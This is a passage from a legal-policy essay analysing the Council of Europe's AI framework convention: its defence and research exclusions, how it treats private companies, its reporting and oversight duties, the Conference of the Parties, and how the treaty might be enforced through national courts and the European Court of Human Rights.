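Under Article 3(4), matters relating to national defence "do not fall within the scope" of the treaty, so it places no obligations on a Party for an AI system that selects military targets. The clause doesn't make this exclusion conditional on respect for human rights, although the Explanatory Report notes that other international law still applies. The wording comes from the 1949 Statute of the Council of Europe, which keeps national defence out of the organisation's remit.

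Babická and Giacomin reply that the Statute keeps the organisation out of matters such as military spending, alliances and the conduct of operations, but not out of human rights. The European Convention on Human Rights allows states to suspend some rights in wartime, which would make no sense if the Convention did not apply in wartime. They also worry that technology developed for armies is later put to civilian use. However, the exclusion would not cover that later use, so a police force that bought a former military system for ordinary crime-fighting would have to follow the treaty's rules when using it.

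The argument for dealing with weapons elsewhere is stronger. In 2023 the Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly considered the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons the proper forum for rules on autonomous weapons. But this does not explain why the treaty leaves out everything else related to defence.

### Research, and models that never leave the lab

Article 3(3) excludes research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing or similar activities could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A university team that trains a diagnostic model on invented patient records is outside the treaty. If the team tests the model by letting it influence real patients' treatment, the treaty probably covers the test.

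Babická and Giacomin object that nobody has to check a system's compliance at this early stage, so developers may build human rights violations into the design. They add that the treaty does not explain how to recognise harmful testing. The Explanatory Report partly answers the first objection by stating that once a system is available for use, it should in principle comply with the treaty, "including in regard to" its design and development. The exclusion therefore only postpones the check for most systems, but a system that is never released may never be checked.

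The treaty does not define "available for use", which could soon matter for the most capable models. In November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that staff at the two companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If a lab did this and thousands of its employees worked with the model every day, it would be unclear whether the lab had made the model "available for use".

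If a lab's employees are using its model, the ordinary meaning of the words suggests that the lab has made it "available for use". Neither the English nor the French text of the treaty requires the model to be available to customers or the public. The AI Act is more explicit, since its definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. But the Explanatory Report lists "supply/making the systems available for use" as a separate stage from deployment and operation. "Supply" suggests handing the system to someone else, which a lab that only uses its model internally never does.

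The employees' use of the model may matter more than this phrase, because the exclusion covers only research and development. Screening job applicants with the model is not research, so the treaty should apply as it would to any other company's hiring tool. If the lab uses the model to help design its successor, the work is research and development on a system that nobody outside the project can use yet. The treaty may well exclude that work, unless the work itself could interfere with rights, for example because the model can act on other people's computers without supervision.

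Even if the treaty did apply, it might change little for the lab. Because the lab is a private actor, its government would have to address the risks but could choose to do so through voluntary measures.

### Was the flexibility worth it?

The month before the treaty was adopted, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe called the separate treatment of companies "a significant loophole" in its opinion *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy* (2024). Many AI systems come from private firms, and the European Court of Human Rights already requires states to protect people against abuses by private actors. In an open letter that Ævarsdóttir quotes, civil society groups warned against giving companies "a blank check". The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions, an observer at the talks, saw "an important protection gap".

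The usual reply is that a stricter treaty would have attracted fewer states. Ævarsdóttir criticises the result but accepts that some governments would not agree to equal coverage and that a treaty for several continents needs some flexibility. The four states that reportedly wanted to leave companies out have all signed, which they might not have done under Option A. But this supports giving those states an exception, not removing the default for everyone. Campaigners wrote to the US Secretary of State that the United States could seek a derogation for itself without asking other countries to give up safeguards. An opt-out would have given reluctant governments nearly the same freedom, but they would have had to declare openly that they were using it.

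The Assembly wanted to delete the defence clause and let Parties restrict the treaty only where "necessary" to protect security or defence. The Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty without that change. Ævarsdóttir points out that the European Convention on Human Rights and the UN's International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights also handle security by allowing limited restrictions. So does the Council of Europe's modernised data protection convention. Amnesty International opposed blanket exemptions for security, defence and research.

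Defenders of the exclusions can answer that those human rights treaties still bind the states that have joined them. A person under unlawful surveillance in Norway or the United Kingdom can still go to the European Court of Human Rights. This is their strongest reply, because the AI treaty was never meant to create new human rights. But the exclusions do remove the treaty's procedural duties, which may matter most in secret work, where people seldom know they have anything to complain about. The Council of Europe's conference of non-governmental organisations argued the reverse, that if the treaty merely applies existing rights to AI, there is no good reason to exempt national security from it.

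The treaty allows Parties to amend their private-sector declarations at any time. The drafters expect governments that start with other measures to develop their approach as their regulation of companies evolves, and the Assembly hopes that reporting and peer pressure will push them towards full coverage. Ævarsdóttir expected every Council of Europe member that ratified to choose the full chapters, and the Assembly urged them all to do so. Of the two members that have made a declaration so far, only Norway chose the full chapters. Article 3 does not require amendments to strengthen a declaration, so a later Norwegian government could switch to "other appropriate measures" by notifying the Secretary General.

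## How compliance is checked and how the treaty compares with soft law

Suppose the Convention is in force and the country with the fraud-scoring software is a Party. The government has kept its old laws, and benefits offices still refuse to tell claimants why the software flagged them. That probably falls short of Article 14. Several bodies could notice the problem under the treaty, but none of them can force the government to fix it.

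### The report and the national overseer

Article 24 of the Convention requires each Party to report to the Conference of the Parties within two years of joining, and "periodically" after that. The report must describe what the Party has done to apply the treaty to public authorities and to address risks from companies. As Ævarsdóttir points out, it need not cover activities exempted on national security grounds. Each Party writes its own report, and Article 24 does not specify whether anyone outside the Conference may read it.

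The Conference decides the format of the reports, so it first needs rules of procedure, which it must adopt within twelve months of the treaty's entry into force. If the treaty entered into force on 1 May 2027, the rules would be due by 1 May 2028 and the first reports a year later. Ævarsdóttir welcomed the twelve-month limit, a late addition to the draft, because it will help the first Parties to report on time.

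A claimant would probably start with a national body. Article 26 requires each Party to set up or designate at least one body to oversee compliance, and to ensure that it works independently and impartially and has the necessary powers, expertise and resources. These are some of the firmest duties in the treaty. An existing data protection authority or equality body could take on the role.

The overseer's powers will vary by country, though. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report accepts oversight functions "embedded within particular government bodies", provided that the overseer is independent enough of the people it supervises. A unit inside the welfare ministry might qualify if the minister could not give it instructions. The Parliamentary Assembly wanted Article 26 to list investigative powers and the power to act on complaints, but the final text lists neither. One country's overseer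 might be able to search the benefits office's files and order changes, while another's could only write to the office.

Article 26 also describes the task as overseeing compliance with the treaty's obligations "as given effect by the Parties". A cautious overseer could take this to mean that it should check only whether the benefits office follows national rules, not whether those rules satisfy the treaty.

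### The Conference of the Parties

If the national body does nothing, other governments may raise the matter in the Conference. Article 23 sets no timetable for meetings. The Secretary General convenes the Conference "whenever necessary", and must do so if the Committee of Ministers or a majority of the Parties asks. The Conference can identify problems and make specific recommendations on how to interpret and apply the treaty. For example, it might recommend that claimants receive a list of the factors behind a fraud score. According to the Explanatory Report, these recommendations are not legally binding, but Parties should take them into account in good faith.

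Article 23 does not expressly allow the Conference to review a particular Party's record. Ævarsdóttir would have preferred an explicit power, but she thinks that the powers to identify problems and make recommendations provide a sufficient legal basis. That seems right, since there would be little point in collecting reports that nobody may assess. A government that disliked the scrutiny could still dispute her reading in the Conference itself, where every Party is represented. The rules of procedure could settle the matter, but the Parties must adopt them by consensus, so any one Party can delay their adoption.

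Voting could be another difficulty. An EU document on EU Monitor confirms that the Union will seek its 27 votes when the Parties negotiate these rules. If the treaty entered into force with the minimum of five Parties, including the EU, and the other four had one vote each, the EU would hold 27 of the 31 votes. The others would have an obvious reason to resist this, or to insist that the Conference decide everything by consensus, which would allow a government to block criticism of itself.

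The Conference can restrict a Party's participation only in two rare cases, and neglecting the AI treaty is not one of them. The first is when the Party has lost its Council of Europe membership for seriously violating the organisation's basic principles. The second, for a Party that was never a member, is when the Committee of Ministers has broken off relations with it on similar grounds.

### Disputes, reservations and leaving

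Another Party could also start a formal dispute. Article 29 requires the two sides to seek a settlement through negotiation or "any other peaceful means of their choice", including the Conference. The treaty creates no court, no penalty and no international body to which the claimant could complain.

States can still use the courts that already exist. Norway, Switzerland, Japan and the United Kingdom have accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in advance for many kinds of dispute, so a case between two of them is conceivable. But Norway seems very unlikely to sue Switzerland over how a Swiss city treats Swiss benefit claimants.

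Article 34 bars all reservations except one for federal states. A federal government that makes this reservation must still apply the treaty to itself. On matters its states or provinces control, it only has to send them the treaty's provisions "with its favourable opinion" and encourage them to act. This could matter in the United States, Canada and Switzerland, where states, provinces and cantons run much of the policing and welfare. The Dutch Treaty Database listed no such reservation in October 2026, but a signatory can still make one when it ratifies.

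A Party can leave at any time without giving a reason. Under Article 35, its departure takes effect three to four months after the Secretary General receives notice. The European Convention on Human Rights is stricter, since a state cannot leave in its first five years and must then give six months' notice. A government facing an awkward review of its AI policy could leave before the Conference next met. Its other human rights obligations would remain, but its duties to report and to maintain an oversight mechanism would end.

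### A three-part test

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) proposes three properties for comparing international agreements that differ this much in strength. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds those it addresses. Precision is how clearly it defines what they must do. Delegation is how far third parties, such as courts or agencies, have authority to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes. Each is a matter of degree, and an agreement can score high on one and low on another. By design, these properties don't measure how strict a rule's content is or whether states comply with it.

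The table applies the test to the Convention, the AI Act and the OECD AI Principles, as the OECD's 2019 recommendation is usually known.

| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | Low: governments endorse them without a legal duty | Low: broad values such as transparency and accountability | Low: OECD committees follow progress but cannot rule on it |
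| The Convention, once in force | High overall, though some articles require only an attempt | Mostly low; the duties to report and to name an overseer are clearer | Low: national overseers with unspecified powers, and a Conference that can only recommend |
| AI Act | High: binds companies and public authorities directly | Fairly high: detailed duties, with some disputed terms | High: regulators can impose fines, and courts have the last word |

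The AI Act is the easiest to grade. It allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for the practices it bans. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules, but this doesn't change the Act's score.

The Convention is harder to grade because its duties vary in strength. Abbott and colleagues' scale of obligation puts unconditional duties at the top, followed by duties with conditions or escape clauses, and then by merely hortatory ones, such as the rule that members of the International Monetary Fund shall "seek to promote" economic stability. Article 5 of the Convention, which calls for measures that "seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI to undermine democracy, belongs at about the same level as the IMF rule, while Article 26 is much nearer the top.

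The treaty's low score for delegation is also debatable. Abbott and colleagues count authority given to domestic courts and agencies as well as international ones, so a country that appointed a powerful regulator under Article 26 would deserve a higher score. But that score would apply only to that country, because the treaty does not guarantee such a regulator.

High obligation with low precision and low delegation is a familiar combination. Abbott and colleagues cite the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer and the Council of Europe's own Framework Convention for the Protection of National Minorities as examples. They call such in-between forms "soft" even though the treaties are legally binding, a wider use of the word than most lawyers would accept.

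### The case against the treaty

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, took part in the negotiations as a member of the EU's delegation. On 11 March 2024, as the last plenary opened, the EDPS (2024) warned that the draft could be a missed opportunity. It was concerned that the provisions were so general and "largely declarative" that countries would inevitably apply them differently, which would undermine legal certainty and the treaty's added value. The EDPS also wanted "red lines" against unacceptable uses of AI, and suggested following the Council of Europe's biomedicine convention, which has a protocol banning human cloning.

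The EDPS was commenting on a draft, but the final text still bans nothing and remains very general. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which represented the Council of Europe's conference of non-governmental organisations, likened the approved treaty to an "(empty) eggshell" in *Council of Europe AI Convention adopted* (2024).

Vague wording alone does not make a law weak. As Abbott and colleagues point out, the American Sherman Act of 1890 bans conspiracies "in restraint of trade", a very broad phrase, but courts and agencies have worked out over the years what it covers. International rules rarely have such interpreters, so governments usually interpret vague rules about their own conduct themselves.

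In the benefits case, the AI treaty lets the same government decide whether the fraud score affects human rights "significantly", whether a non-binding circular is an adequate measure, and what to write in its report. Stoyanova accepts that human rights law cannot yet supply the detail the treaty lacks. Abbott and colleagues observe that some treaty provisions are too general for anyone to assess compliance meaningfully, which casts doubt on their legal force. If nobody can prove a breach, making the rule binding achieves little, and the OECD Principles might have achieved as much without five years of preparation.

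This argument is strong against Article 13, which "calls upon" Parties to enable safe testing, and against most of the general principles, but weaker against the procedural duties. A government that files no report, names no oversight body or offers no way to complain has plainly breached the treaty, whereas it would have broken no law by endorsing the OECD Principles and then doing nothing.

Governments also seem to have expected the treaty to have an effect, since they argued until the final days about whether it should cover companies. Abbott and colleagues argue that the care states take over the wording of treaties in general suggests that they think binding form makes a difference. But Abbott and colleagues also say that researchers still need to establish whether it does so in practice, especially where delegation is weak.

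### What a breach would lead to

Defenders of the treaty can point out that breaking it has legal consequences. Under the law of state responsibility, a state that breaches a treaty, even unintentionally, is responsible for the breach and must repair any injury it caused. Other states can make legal claims against it and, within limits, take measures such as suspending aid. Abbott and colleagues add that when a rule is binding, a government can no longer reply that compliance does not suit its interests, and has to argue about the rule's text, purpose and permitted exceptions.

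However, someone has to bring the claim. Under the traditional rule described by Abbott and colleagues, only an injured state may complain, and here the injured person is usually a citizen of the state at fault, so no other state has been injured. The International Court of Justice has since relaxed that rule for some treaties. In 2012 it held that any party to the UN Convention against Torture could demand that Senegal comply, even if that party had not been injured itself. Other Parties to the AI treaty could argue that they too have a common interest in compliance, but governments seldom strain relations with another country over how it treats its own people. State responsibility therefore gives critics abroad a better argument but does little for the injured person.

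### National courts

The claimant might do better in her own country's courts. The EDPS understood that the treaty would not be self-executing, meaning that judges could not apply it directly without national legislation. The wording supports this, since the duties fall on states. Judges can still use a treaty to interpret other law. British courts, for example, presume that Parliament does not intend to break the country's treaty obligations. If a welfare statute were ambiguous about what claimants may see, a court could choose the reading that gives them the information, but the treaty would not help if the statute clearly denied them access.

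The effect could be greater in the EU. Agreements that the Union concludes rank above ordinary EU legislation, so the Court of Justice of the European Union would have to interpret the AI Act consistently with the Convention as far as possible. That would give the treaty an authoritative interpreter for 27 countries, though only for the EU's own obligations. However, the court normally strikes down EU legislation for conflicting with a treaty only if the treaty provision is unconditional and sufficiently precise, and few of the Convention's provisions would pass that test.

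### The court in Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights is the most promising route, since it often draws on other Council of Europe treaties. Stoyanova cites the legal scholar Jacques Ziller, who expects the Court to draw on the AI treaty too.

Suppose the claimant loses in her national courts and complains to the European Court of Human Rights that the secrecy of the score violated her right to private life. The Court could not find a breach of the AI treaty, because it rules only on the European Convention on Human Rights and its protocols. But it could cite Article 14 of the AI treaty, though loosely worded, as evidence of the safeguards that European governments consider proper. If she won, the judgment would bind her government, and the Committee of Ministers would supervise its response.

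In *Demir and Baykara v. Turkey* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights held that it may take account of treaties that the state before it has not ratified. The AI treaty could therefore affect even states that stay out of it. For example, the Court could refer to the treaty in a case against Türkiye, which has not signed it.

The treaty's generality would be an obstacle here too. In *Chapman v. the United Kingdom* (2001), a Gypsy woman complained that the authorities would not let her live in a caravan on her own land. The Court saw an emerging European consensus on the special needs of minorities and mentioned the national minorities convention. But it found the consensus too vague to guide its decision, because the convention set out general principles and the states had been unable to agree on how to implement them. A government defending its use of AI would surely cite that reasoning.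 The treaty's more concrete articles, such as Article 14 on information and complaints, seem more likely to influence the Court than Article 7 on human dignity, though Stoyanova may be right that abstract duties need not be weak.

The European Court of Human Rights cannot hear claims against the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel or Uruguay. Rotenberg (2025) explains in *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* that the Court oversees the European Convention on Human Rights in the Council of Europe's member states, and that the non-European states joined the AI negotiations only as observers. They are not parties to the European Convention on Human Rights, and ratifying the AI treaty would not make them parties. Uruguay has accepted the jurisdiction of a comparable court, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, but the United States and Canada have not.

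### Can monitoring make up for vague duties?

The national minorities convention, which opened for signature in 1995 and entered into force in 1998, is a useful precedent because its duties are just as loose. It does not even define "national minority". It has no court and no procedure for individual complaints, and its Parties report on themselves roughly every five years.

But it also has an advisory committee of 18 independent experts, which the treaty itself provides for. The experts visit the country, talk to minority organisations as well as officials, and write an opinion. The Committee of Ministers then adopts its own recommendations. Neither document is binding, but the government cannot control what the experts hear or write. When Abbott and colleagues rated this convention low on delegation in the summer of 2000, the experts had not yet adopted their first opinions on individual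 countries.

Monitoring has had mixed results, and seems to have helped where a government was open to persuasion. In 2014 the United Kingdom recognised the Cornish as a national minority under the convention, after the experts had raised the subject in their opinions. Cornish campaigners had also pressed for recognition, so the decision was not due to the experts alone. Two years later the government stopped its dedicated funding for the Cornish language, and the experts could only criticise the decision. Denmark has continued to apply the convention only to its German minority, although the experts have repeatedly asked it to consider others, such as the Roma.

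The AI treaty does not provide for a committee of independent experts. Government representatives will sit in its Conference, and they may hesitate to criticise others if their own record is to be reviewed next. Article 23(6) lets the Conference propose ways "to engage relevant expertise" to the Committee of Ministers, so the Parties could still ask for an expert committee. Without one, a review would depend heavily on what each government chose to report.

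Committees of government representatives can still be useful. Jan Kleijssen, a former Council of Europe director whom Ævarsdóttir quotes, was disappointed with the AI treaty but believes the Conference could play a crucial role. He credits the committees under the organisation's data protection and cybercrime treaties with making those treaties global benchmarks. Rotenberg counts 76 Parties to the cybercrime convention, so such a treaty can spread widely, but this doesn't show that its Parties comply. Those committees also had more specific rules to work with than the AI treaty provides.

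The Parties could also make the duties more precise. Formal amendments need approval by the Committee of Ministers and acceptance by every Party, and the drafters intended them mainly for minor changes. They expected bigger changes to come through protocols. The 1985 ozone treaty, for example, set general duties and led within two years to the Montreal Protocol, which set detailed binding rules and later gained a procedure for dealing with non-compliance. The AI treaty has no protocol so far.
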